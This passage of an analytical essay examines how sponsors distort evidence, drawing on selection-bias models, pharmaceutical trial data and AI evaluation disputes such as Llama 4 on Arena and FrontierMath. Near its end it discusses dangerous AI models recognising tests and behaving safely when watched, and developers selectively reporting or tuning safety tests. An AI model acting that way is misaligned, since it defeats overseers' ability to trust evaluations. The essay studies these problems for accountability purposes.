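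Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the sponsor in this model knows in advance how favourable each researcher's method is, which no real company could. They built another model in which the sponsor starts out ignorant and learns whom to fund from the results. It has 100 scientists and runs for 400 rounds, and the sponsor makes half its choices at random to keep exploring. The sponsor still disrupted the scientists' agreement on the truth, and when their methods varied enough, it could bring them to agree on the opposite. The original result therefore doesn't depend on the sponsor's advance knowledge.

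In the same model, a second funder that chose scientists at random partly counteracted the sponsor. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto take this as a reason to explore funding lotteries, which usually draw from proposals that have passed a quality check. But random selection works in the model partly because the scientists' methods have, on average, a 55% chance of confirming the correct hypothesis. If most tests for some danger in AI models were too easy, a lottery would mostly pick those.

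The researchers in Holman and Bruner's model also take one another's results at face value. A real cardiologist could ask whether a colleague had counted deaths or extra heartbeats, and adjust for the answer. The model is therefore best read as showing what happens when people don't adjust, perhaps because the favoured method has become so common that nobody thinks to ask which method was used.

AI developers that hire outside evaluators could have the same effect on their field. Evaluators bring their own tests, and some tests find fewer problems than others. A group whose methods gave reassuring results might get more contracts, see more unreleased models and train more of the next evaluators, even if everyone in it was honest. Beyermann argues in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science* that the rules for getting a drug onto the market limit this kind of influence by limiting the diversity of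 methods. Required tests for AI models would similarly leave a developer fewer evaluators to choose between, though they might discourage the invention of better tests.

### Passing on other people's results

Sponsors can mislead people without funding any research. In 1954 the tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that promoted research favourable to smoking and questioned the rest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models this strategy and calls it selective sharing.

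In their model, scientists compare an established option that succeeds 50% of the time with a new one that is slightly better, perhaps 55%. The scientists know only that the new option is either a little better or a little worse. Each scientist who favours the new option tries it a fixed number of times per round and shares the results with colleagues. Policymakers start out doubtful about the new option and run no studies of their own, but learn from some of the scientists.

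In a model by Weatherall and colleagues, policymakers hear from scientists and from a propagandist, who sees all the scientists' results in each round and passes on only those that favour the established option. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings and examined those where the scientists reached the truth. Without the propagandist, the policymakers ended up nearly as accurate as the scientists. When the propagandist was present, they became almost certain of the wrong answer in many settings, though every study they had seen was honest and properly conducted.

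The propagandist depends on chance to produce misleading results. If the new option succeeds 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies will show fewer than five successes. With 1,000 trials per study, fewer than one study in 1,000 will show fewer than 500 successes. Large studies therefore protected the policymakers, as did large differences between the options and listening to more scientists. Having more scientists in the field did not always help, because if policymakers still listened to the same number, the extra studies could give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

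In a second version, the propagandist runs studies with the same methods as everyone else and publishes only those that favour the established option. A propagandist with a fixed budget does best by running the smallest studies possible. With enough money for 1,000 trials, it could run 1,000 studies of one trial each, publish the 450 or so failures and make it look as if the new option never worked. A single study of 1,000 trials would almost certainly give it nothing to publish. An AI developer would gain the same advantage by splitting one large test into many small ones and reporting them selectively.

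Weatherall and colleagues think selective sharing is often the more effective strategy, because it costs less and the studies are independent. Even excellent research can serve the purpose. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer, because his findings helped draw attention away from cigarettes.

Selection can also mislead without bad intentions. In another version, a journalist replaces the propagandist and tries to be fair by reporting one result supporting each side in every round. The policymakers still move towards the truth, but never faster than if the journalist had reported two randomly chosen results, and often much more slowly.

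These are simulations, so they can't show how much the tobacco industry's strategy changed what people believed. Weatherall and colleagues rely on historical evidence for that. They say their policymakers update rationally on all the available evidence, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because the policymakers never consider that somebody chose the studies they are reading. Weatherall and colleagues recognise that people might be able to adjust for this, and leave how and when that would work to future research.

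### Where the reader learns the rule

Adjusting for the selection can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that 20 scientists each try the new option ten times, and that its success rate is either 55% or 45%. The propagandist sends a policymaker five studies, each with four successes in ten. If she takes them at face value, they favour the lower rate by about 7 to 1. But suppose she knows that there were 20 studies and that the propagandist sends her every one with fewer than five successes. She can then infer that the other 15 each had at least five. Taken together, the five studies she has seen and the 15 she hasn't favour the higher rate by about 53 to 1.

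So probability theory can account for selection. A Bayesian asks how probable the whole report is, including the fact that somebody chose which results to include. If she knows the selection rule, she can include it in the calculation and draw the right conclusion from a biased sample, as the reader of the best of ten scores did. Someone who holds the third view, that the sponsor's identity should carry no weight of its own, can therefore say that readers don't need the sponsor's name once they know the selection rule as part of the study's design.

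A reader who doesn't know the rule can still assign probabilities to the possibilities. Given the same three published passes, she might think it equally likely that the developer chose three tests in advance or ran ten and published any three passes. The chance of this card is then (0.857 + 1) / 2 = 0.93 if the model is safe and (0.125 + 0.945) / 2 = 0.54 if it is dangerous. She should be about 63% confident that the model is safe.

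This is lower than 69%, the midpoint between 87% and 51%, because the three passes on the card are also evidence that the developer picked its results. A developer that picks from ten tests will almost always have three passes to show, whereas one that fixed three in advance will sometimes have to report a failure. Three passes should therefore raise her probability that the developer picked its results, from 50% to 66%.

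By the same reasoning, a published failure should lower her confidence in the model but raise her confidence in the developer's reporting. Published failures are a limited safeguard, though, because a developer that understood this reasoning could publish a harmless one to seem candid.

But the reader can't get the starting figure of 50% by examining the three tests, however closely, because they would look the same whether the developer had run three tests or ten. The developer could tell her that it ran only three, but then she would be relying on an interested party for the fact that determines how much its evidence is worth.

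If the field had a shared convention of registering tests in advance, a reader could learn the rule used to select them without trusting any company's account of itself. Without one, the reader has to learn it from someone who saw the tests being chosen. An outside evaluator may be able to vouch for every detail of her own test and still not know how many other groups the developer hired, or what it had already tried in-house.

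## What medical research shows about sponsors and results

If sponsors select what readers see, sponsored studies should favour the sponsor unusually often, even when they are as well made as other studies. Medicine is a good place to check this because most clinical trial reports list their funders. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry's influence since the mid-1990s, many of them comparing industry-funded trials with others.

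### The gap between funders

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., Cochrane, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It examined whether the sponsored studies favoured the sponsor's product more often and whether their methods were worse. Each risk ratio below is the share of industry-sponsored studies with a given feature, divided by the share of other studies with that feature.

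| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 60% of non-industry studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76% of industry studies did. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for this ratio, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The conclusions of industry studies also matched their results less often, so people who read only the conclusions of these studies are more likely to misunderstand the results.

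Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. Reviewers normally check whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the next assignment from the people enrolling patients, kept track of patients and reported the outcomes they had planned to report. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between industry and other studies on any of these. Industry did better on blinding, or keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. Bero notes in *Influences on evidence* (2018) that trials without blinding tend to exaggerate how well a drug works, so better blinding should have made industry's results less favourable.

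Lexchin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2003. They found 13 studies that compared the quality of trials by funder, and none reported that industry-funded trials were worse. Of the nine that included a statistical analysis, four found they were better. But industry-funded research was much more likely than other research to favour the sponsor, with an odds ratio of 4.05 (95% confidence interval 2.98 to 5.51).

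Most of the difference between that figure and 1.27 may come from the choice of measure. If 70% of other studies are favourable, the odds of a favourable result are 7 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 4.05 gives about 9.5 to 1, or 90%, which is only 1.29 times 70%. The claim in the case for and against flat discounts, that conflicts of interest make favourable results up to four times as likely, may rest on an odds ratio like this one. If so, the effect is much smaller than it seemed.

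Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that the standard checks can't explain. The data support the claim that the checks can't explain the gap in results more firmly than the claim that bias causes it. The gap could also come from any other difference between the two groups of studies that the checks don't cover. Two well-known investigations in psychiatry help to narrow down the cause. One looked at what companies published, and the other at how they set up their comparisons.

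### Antidepressant trials that doctors never saw

A company seeking FDA approval for a drug must register in advance every trial it intends to use as evidence. The FDA therefore knows about trials that never appear in a journal. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues used the FDA's files to check the published record of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and more than 12,000 patients. The table uses their figures as reported in *Reporting bias in medical research*.

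| FDA's judgment of the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

The published articles reported positive results for 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. According to the FDA, the true share was 38 of 74, or 51%. The articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective, on average, than the FDA's data did.

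The missing trials distorted that count most, but the rewritten ones mattered too. Of the 48 published successes, 11 were trials that the FDA had not considered successful. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (2018) extends the comparison to 105 trials and reports that ten negative trials became positive in print because the articles left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Without the FDA's reviews, nobody could have known that these trials had failed by their own protocols.

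The funnel plot, the usual statistical method for detecting missing studies, did not work for published antidepressant trials. It charts each trial's result against its precision, and should look lopsided if small trials with disappointing results are missing. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* compares FDA data with the published articles. The effects of all 12 drugs were smaller in the FDA data, by between 10% and 41%, yet the funnel plots of the published trials showed no asymmetry for any of them. Two of the drugs had no unpublished trials, but their effects were still 10% and 11% smaller in the FDA data, presumably because of what the articles had left out.

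Turner and colleagues compared each trial with its own published version, so the drug, the dose, the patients and the quality of the work were the same in both. That makes the study a very clean test of the effect of publication, and strong evidence that a set of mostly accurate articles can badly mislead a reader.

It is weaker evidence about sponsors in particular. Companies had registered all 74 trials, so there was no comparison with independent researchers, who also leave disappointing results unpublished. The totals also don't show who decided against publishing. An author may lose interest in a failed trial, or a journal may reject it.

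Court documents show that results were reported selectively for at least one drug, gabapentin. Companies sponsored trials of it for conditions it wasn't approved to treat, and Bero reports that internal papers contained instructions to staff to publish trials with positive results and not those with negative ones. She and her colleagues obtained documents on 20 of the trials and found that 12 had been published. In 8 of those 12, the main outcome in the article differed from the one in the original plan.

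How much companies hide also varies. *A test for reporting bias in trial networks* describes selective reporting as strong for antidepressant trials but weak for antipsychotic trials, based on the same kind of comparison with FDA files. Applying the antidepressant correction to every psychiatric drug would therefore overcorrect the results for some of them.

### Antipsychotics that each beat the others

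By the early 2000s, several companies were selling newer drugs for schizophrenia and had begun testing them against one another. Heres, Davis and colleagues collected reports of these trials in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006). They removed the drug names and doses from 30 abstracts of company-sponsored trials, then asked two physicians who didn't know the sponsor to rate which drug came out better. The physicians rated the sponsor's drug better in 27 of the 30.

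Trials comparing Eli Lilly's olanzapine with Janssen's risperidone tended to favor the drug made by whichever company paid for the trial. These results contradict each other unless the trials used different standards to decide which drug was better.

Heres and colleagues then read the full reports to see how this might have happened. One likely reason was dose. Evidence from the mid-1990s suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement problems without working any better. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some of its own trials, while competitors consistently used higher doses, and several of their trials allowed 10 or 12 mg. For olanzapine, the dose was sometimes too low, with some trials capping it at 15 mg although 20 mg was the most effective dose. A badly chosen dose can make a rival drug look harsher or weaker even in a trial that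 is randomised, blinded and accurately reported.

The choice of patients could also affect results. Risperidone had been on sale for years before some of its competitors, so a new trial might enrol people who had already tried it without success. Researchers rarely reported whether they had excluded such patients. Some trials also used a standard of equivalence so generous that a drug could meet it with little more than 60% of its rival's effect.

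Heres did not isolate the effect of the choice of comparison and dose in the way that Turner isolated the effect of publication. Heres and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that any of these choices changed a result, and that someone would have to rerun a trial without the suspected fault to find out. Their physicians also rated abstracts, so a favourable rating could reflect careful wording as well as a convenient dose.

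Selective publication alone could have produced the whole pattern. If the drugs were equally good, each trial would have an even chance of favouring its sponsor. If companies then published, rewrote and withheld results at the rates Turner found for antidepressants, about 94% of the published reports would favour the sponsor, more than Heres found. The FDA comparison for antipsychotics showed only weak selective reporting, which counts against this explanation, though head-to-head trials done for marketing may have been published and reported differently from trials done for approval. Dose and comparison probably explain part of the pattern, but these data don't show how much.

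Later work suggests that the drugs did differ. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pools 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Olanzapine reduced overall symptoms more than risperidone and quetiapine did, and risperidone reduced them more than quetiapine did. On that measure, two of the three claims in Heres's title were right and the third was wrong. Pooling trials from rival sponsors can evidently produce a sensible ranking, but only if each rival has paid for trials.

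### Do companies just back better drugs?

The most innocent explanation of the funding gap is that companies test drugs they already expect to work. A company has usually seen earlier data and has good reason not to spend millions on a drug that is likely to fail. It would then get more favourable results than a public funder that investigates doubtful treatments, even if none of the trials were biased.

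Lexchin and colleagues thought it unlikely that companies were funding trials of drugs they expected to succeed, since the evidence they had suggested that researchers couldn't predict how trials would turn out. Turner's figures also suggest that antidepressant makers couldn't reliably pick successful drugs, because only 51% of their registered trials succeeded. Confidence in a drug can't explain why the success rate appeared to be 94% in the journals.

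The antipsychotic trials are harder to explain this way, because two companies can't both be right to expect their own drug to beat the other's in the same comparison. They could both be right if their trials compared the drugs in different ways. Heres and colleagues give the example of a company whose drug is known to cause little weight gain and which compares its effect on weight with that of a drug known to cause a lot. The company's drug will do better on that measure. The other company could pick a symptom that its own drug relieves better. Both results would be accurate, but an abstract would mislead readers if it reported one drug as better overall.

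Another innocent explanation is trial size. Many of the papers that compare funders count a trial as favourable if it finds a statistically significant benefit, and larger trials are more likely to detect a real one. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50%, a trial with 100 patients in each group has roughly a 30% chance of a significant result, and one with 400 in each group has roughly an 80% chance. If companies can afford larger trials, that alone will give them more favourable results. Heres and colleagues complain that independent trials are often too small to find anything, and the nine in their own collection had between 9 and 113 patients per group. The standard checks on methods don't rule this explanation out, because a small trial can pass all of them.

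Trial size can't explain the other findings, though. A larger trial should be better at detecting when the sponsor's drug is worse, and running larger trials gives a company no reason to leave failures unpublished.

Companies may also test new treatments against weaker alternatives. Lexchin and colleagues report that among trials of treatments for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, 60% of those funded by industry compared a new treatment with a placebo or no treatment, while 21% of publicly funded trials did. Roig-Loscertales would call this a legitimate choice, but a doctor who already has a good drug can't learn from such a trial whether the new one is better.

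The gap doesn't appear everywhere. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found the opposite in animal experiments on these cholesterol drugs. Even there, 18 of the 19 sponsored studies drew favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others, although that difference could be due to chance. The sponsored studies may have given lower efficacy estimates because a company doing animal experiments still has to decide whether to pay for human trials, and an exaggerated result would cost it money. Its interest in a favourable result may grow once it has a product to sell.

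These findings make it unlikely that sponsors get favorable results only by choosing good drugs and testing them well. Companies' larger trials and earlier knowledge probably explain some of the 1.27, but nobody has shown how much. The antidepressant files show that selective publication can make a group of drugs look much more successful, and a reader checking the published trials one at a time would have missed most of that effect.

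### How far this carries over to AI

The 1.27 figure doesn't apply to AI safety evaluations, because it mostly describes trials in which the sponsor hopes to find a benefit. A drug company has a commercial reason to run sensitive trials of efficacy, since a small, careless trial will probably find nothing and lose it money. An AI developer testing for dangerous capabilities hopes to find nothing, and a weak test tends to give it that result, so commercial interest could push it towards insensitive tests.

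Medical studies of harm, such as the disputed experiments on bisphenol A, are a closer comparison for AI safety evaluations. The Cochrane review is of little help here because its ratio for harms comes from four papers, and the confidence interval ranges from favourable results being about a third less common in industry studies to nearly three times as common.

The finding that sponsored trials are well made may not apply to AI safety tests either. According to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero explained that the methods of drug trials seldom differ by sponsor, largely because they are often regulated. AI developers have no comparable binding rules on how to run a safety test, so their methods could differ from those of outsiders in ways that medical reviewers no longer expect to see in drug trials.

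As in drug trials, the sponsor of an AI evaluation can influence the result without making the study unsound. Elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's behavior, is like dose. Stopping after a few prompts, when a determined attacker would try hundreds, is like capping a drug at 15 mg. Choosing which version of a model to test is like choosing which patients to enroll, and SecureBio found widely different refusal rates for variants of GPT-6.2 Astra. This doesn't prove that developers make these choices to suit themselves, but a reader can't rule it out just because each test was done well.

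Checking whether funding affects the results of AI safety evaluations would be harder than it was in medicine. A drug stays the same for decades, which gives independent researchers time to run their own trials and reviewers time to pool them. An AI model can change during a single evaluation, as the one SecureBio tested did. The developer might well have replaced a version before outsiders had gathered enough results on it to compare them by funder.

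Access is a second problem. A fair comparison needs sponsored and unsponsored tests of the same version of a model, but commissioned and uninvited testers often get different versions. If their results differed, it would be hard to tell whether the sponsor or the version was responsible. Models with downloadable weights, such as gpt-oss, are an exception. For these models, AI research has an advantage over medicine, because rerunning a test takes far less time than a year-long drug trial.

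The most serious difference is probably the lack of a regulator's file. Turner and colleagues found the missing trials because they had a list, made before anyone knew the results, of what the companies had set out to do. Where no outside body holds such a list for AI models, researchers can't calculate the share of failed tests that developers leave out. So the failure to find an equivalent of the 22 unpublished trials is poor evidence that developers publish everything.

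Finally, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug can't do. Patients and doctors can, and blinding was invented partly to deal with that, but in an AI evaluation the problem can come from the thing being tested. In the earlier invented example, safe models always pass the test and dangerous ones fail 90% of the time, so a pass raises a reader's confidence that a model is safe from 50% to 91%. If a dangerous model recognised the test half the time and then behaved safely, it would fail only 45% of the time, and a pass should raise her confidence to just 65%.

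This problem affects independent evaluators as well as commissioned ones if the model recognises both kinds of test. Their results might agree and still be wrong. Lundh and colleagues found the gap in medicine by sorting results by sponsor, but that method wouldn't reveal an error that both groups share.

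## What published AI evaluations show about developers' test selection

The psychiatrists who checked antidepressant trials could compare two complete records. The evidence for AI models is less complete. It comes from a handful of studies and public disputes, each about a different choice that a sponsor can make. Only some of them show that the choice misled readers, while the rest show that it could have.

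### Which subjects developers cover

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares what developers and outsiders publish about seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, uneven performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. On each subject, a report or source scored 0 for reporting nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for a result with enough detail to understand it.

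Developers' reports scored an average of 0.77, and outsiders' scored 2.64. This comparison overstates the difference between the two groups. Reuel and colleagues found outsiders' work by searching for studies of each subject, so nearly every study they found had something to report on it. A developer's release report covers a whole model and gets a zero for every subject it leaves out. Even allowing for this, 0.77 is low, and only 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of labellers and moderators.

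Developers with little to sell also scored low, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. Release reports from universities did best but averaged only 0.77, compared with 0.56 for both companies and non-profits and 0.36 for governments. Some subjects are also hard to measure. Reuel and colleagues think privacy and labour get little coverage partly because nobody has reliable methods for measuring them.

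Environmental cost is more revealing, because developers used to report it. Their coverage fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta likewise gave detailed results on bias for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only vague mentions for the latest release in the study. A developer that measured something for one model and not for the next can hardly say it lacked a method. (The decline wasn't steady. Across all seven subjects, the average was 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.66 in the third.)

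Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One, from a company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said the environment had become a sensitive subject, so companies that didn't want to look bad reported nothing. One interviewee's company was downplaying its work on bias because of the current political climate. Sensitive content got the most attention, partly because it is easier to measure and partly because companies fear that offensive output will damage their reputation. Concern for reputation can evidently lead a company to test one subject thoroughly and say nothing about another. One of the benchmark developers whom Li and colleagues interviewed thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign.

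This is good evidence that developers' interests affect which social harms they report on, though ten anonymous interviews can't show how often. It is poor evidence about how developers test for dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues left out reports by groups such as METR and UK AISI because these deal with other risks, such as biological weapons, and a company could easily neglect its carbon emissions while testing thoroughly for those risks. They also scored reports on how much detail they gave, which doesn't show whether the tests were good.

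In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for words connected with safety. About half (256) mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. The amount written about safety depended mainly on the developer, and a model's popularity explained less than 1% of the variation. The search counted words in disclaimers the same as words in test results, so the study can't show what anyone tested. It does suggest that safety coverage depends more on each company's habits than on how many people rely on the model.

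### Which version they test

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) distinguishes two versions of a model. The pre-mitigation version has no safety measures and refuses nothing, so testing it shows roughly what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the model. The post-mitigation version, which customers normally use, has refusal training or filters, and testing it shows how well those safeguards work.

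When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the main developers in early 2025, few reported test results for their models both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 gave dangerous-capability results only for the model with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models for chemical and biological risks, but didn't say how often that version still refused. Meta summed up its work on those risks for Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without saying which version it had tested. OpenAI did best, with detailed results for both versions of its o1 model.

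Bowen and colleagues tested four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the released models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a filter classified as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on dangerous chemistry | Dangerous requests it complied with |
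|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

A reader who saw only the first column would think o1 and GPT-4o equally worrying, and one who saw only the second would think o1 as safe as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although o1 knew more and so depended more on its safeguards. With 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% is only two answers, but GPT-4o's 50% is too far from the others to be due to chance.

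A developer could object that it needs only one good argument for safety. If the unprotected model can't do anything dangerous, it hardly matters how often the protected one refuses. For a decision about releasing that model, the objection seems right, provided that the evidence of inability is strong and readers know which version produced it. Meta's sentence about Llama 3.1 did not make the version clear. Bowen and colleagues answer that the refusal rate still helps people plan, since a harmless model that complies with everything is a warning about its more capable successor.

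The survey shows that developers had an opportunity to mislead and that readers lost information, but not that any developer picked a version because the result would look better. Anthropic's choice of an unprotected model, for instance, made the test more demanding, because such a model is more likely to reveal a danger.

In 2026, some developers gave outside evaluators more access to models without safeguards, or told readers more about them. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. SecureBio's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra separated variants with and without the classifiers, and Anthropic's June system card described what Mythos 5 could do without safeguards. In early 2025, by contrast, Bowen and colleagues had found that outside evaluators mostly tested models with safeguards in place.

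The clearest example of a misleading version is Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked very high in April 2025 on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that measures popularity. Meta had customised the ranked version to please human judges, and people who downloaded the model got a different one. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They also added the downloadable version to the ranking.

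Yann LeCun later told the *Financial Times*, as he was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was not neutral, since he was criticising Meta's whole AI operation, but his account fits what the leaderboard's operators had said. The score was a distortion, whether or not Meta meant to deceive anyone, because it came from a model that readers couldn't get.

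### How many versions they try first

Chatbot Arena (now just Arena) works by popular vote. A user types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the user picks the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores gives the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

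A model with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers were testing many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names. In a sample of the site's contests from January to March 2025, they counted 27 such models from Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories. The developers saw the results privately and didn't have to publish them. According to the paper's conference version, Meta then published one model that came second on the leaderboard.

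A developer that picks the highest of several scores will tend to pick a lucky one. The size of the resulting gain is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena replied that the gain depended on how much the simulated models varied, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win just under 52% of contests against an equally good model, and said even this would shrink to zero as new users voted on the released model.

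Arena is right about the simulation. If the versions differ in quality, some of the gain comes from finding the best one, and that model's higher score is justified. To separate luck from quality, Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, the company where most of the lead researchers worked. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

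Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer benefits from noise when it picks the best of several scores. The published margins imply a standard deviation of roughly 10 points. If a developer entered 27 identical models with errors of that size, the best would score about 20 points too high by luck. The released model would keep that advantage only until enough new votes came in, so it matters how many votes from before the release count towards its published score.

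Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, as Singh and colleagues disclosed. Arena said it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues counted only four on the main leaderboard and said these were part of their experiment. Arena needs people to trust its rankings. Since September 2025 it has also sold evaluations to AI developers and other customers, a service it announced in *New Product* under its former name, LMArena. The Next Web's *Who decides the best AI?* (2026) reports that the service's annualized revenue soon reached about $30 million. Some of the companies Arena ranks may therefore now be its customers, which would give it a motive to favour them, but this isn't evidence that it has done so.

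Arena first responded that it published a score only for the model a developer eventually released. Willison was disappointed and thought this skipped over the paper's point. Arena's later rules deal with more of the problem. Under its September policy (LMArena, 2025), a score earned before release stays "preliminary" until the released model has collected enough new votes. A later policy (Arena, 2026) also requires the developer of a model that appears on the site shortly before its general release to confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. Arena will remove the model from the ranking if they turn out to differ.

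Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private result and to limit how many versions a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. The 2026 policy includes neither change. Developers may still test as many versions as the site's capacity allows and receive the results privately. New votes should remove most of the luck from the final score, but Arena still doesn't tell readers how many versions the developer tried.

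None of this shows that Meta or anyone else has selected among safety results in the same way. But it could happen wherever a developer privately tests several candidate models, which is normal before a release. A lucky result would also be harder to correct on a safety test, which often uses a fixed set of questions, than on Arena, which gets new votes from new people every day. The result would stand unless someone retested the chosen model with different questions.

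Private trials can also teach a developer how to do well on the test. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and measured them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions drawn from the site and scored by an AI judge. As the share of Arena data in the training rose from zero to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objected that results from fixed questions and an AI judge don't show what would happen with human voters. But those features make the result more relevant to safety testing, since many safety tests also use fixed questions and automatic scoring.

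After the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra did badly on the DNA synthesis task in SecureBio's testing, OpenAI sent an updated one that got a perfect score. OpenAI may have made the model more cautious in general, or it may only have changed how the model handles the kind of request SecureBio had tested. Readers can't tell which from a perfect score on the same test.

### Who owns the questions

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for it, but readers could easily have taken it for independent work when Epoch announced it in November 2024. Soon afterwards, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model.

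According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It can see all of them, and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch withholds. Epoch may test any company's models and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission under the contract to name it publicly as the sponsor. Epoch asked before the November announcement and got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch then named OpenAI, but didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers until critics complained.

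Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's funding either. In its first reply, posted under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that the contract had limited what it could say, but that it should have insisted on being open with contributors. It later clarified that the contract had never stopped it from telling them that an AI company was paying. OpenAI was therefore partly responsible for the late public announcement, but Epoch could have told its contributors much more from the start.

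Epoch also said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train its models on the problems. Training on test questions breaks one of the few firm conventions in machine learning, so this promise mattered to anyone interpreting the o3 score, but outsiders couldn't check it. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's figure. However, The Decoder reported him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the problems it was keeping back.

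Those 50 problems are a useful but limited check. A model that can solve 25% of problems it hasn't seen before would solve 12 or 13 of the 50 on average, but anything from about 7 to 18 would be unsurprising. Epoch would therefore notice if access to the answers had helped a lot, but could easily miss a small advantage. OpenAI also receives the statements of these problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

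The case shows that Epoch and OpenAI gave readers a misleading picture of how independent the benchmark was. It doesn't show that the o3 score was wrong, only that it could have been distorted, and Epoch's account contains no sign that OpenAI trained on the problems. OpenAI had already commissioned Epoch to write even harder problems when Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish that information without being asked.

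A developer that owns a safety test is in a similar position. OpenAI holds the questions for Bio-Probe, its test based on unpublished experiments, so readers have to trust that the model never saw the answers. But training on the answers would raise the score, and a company rarely wants a high score on a test of dangerous knowledge. It would be more tempted to train the model to refuse the questions or answer them badly.

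### How they count the answers

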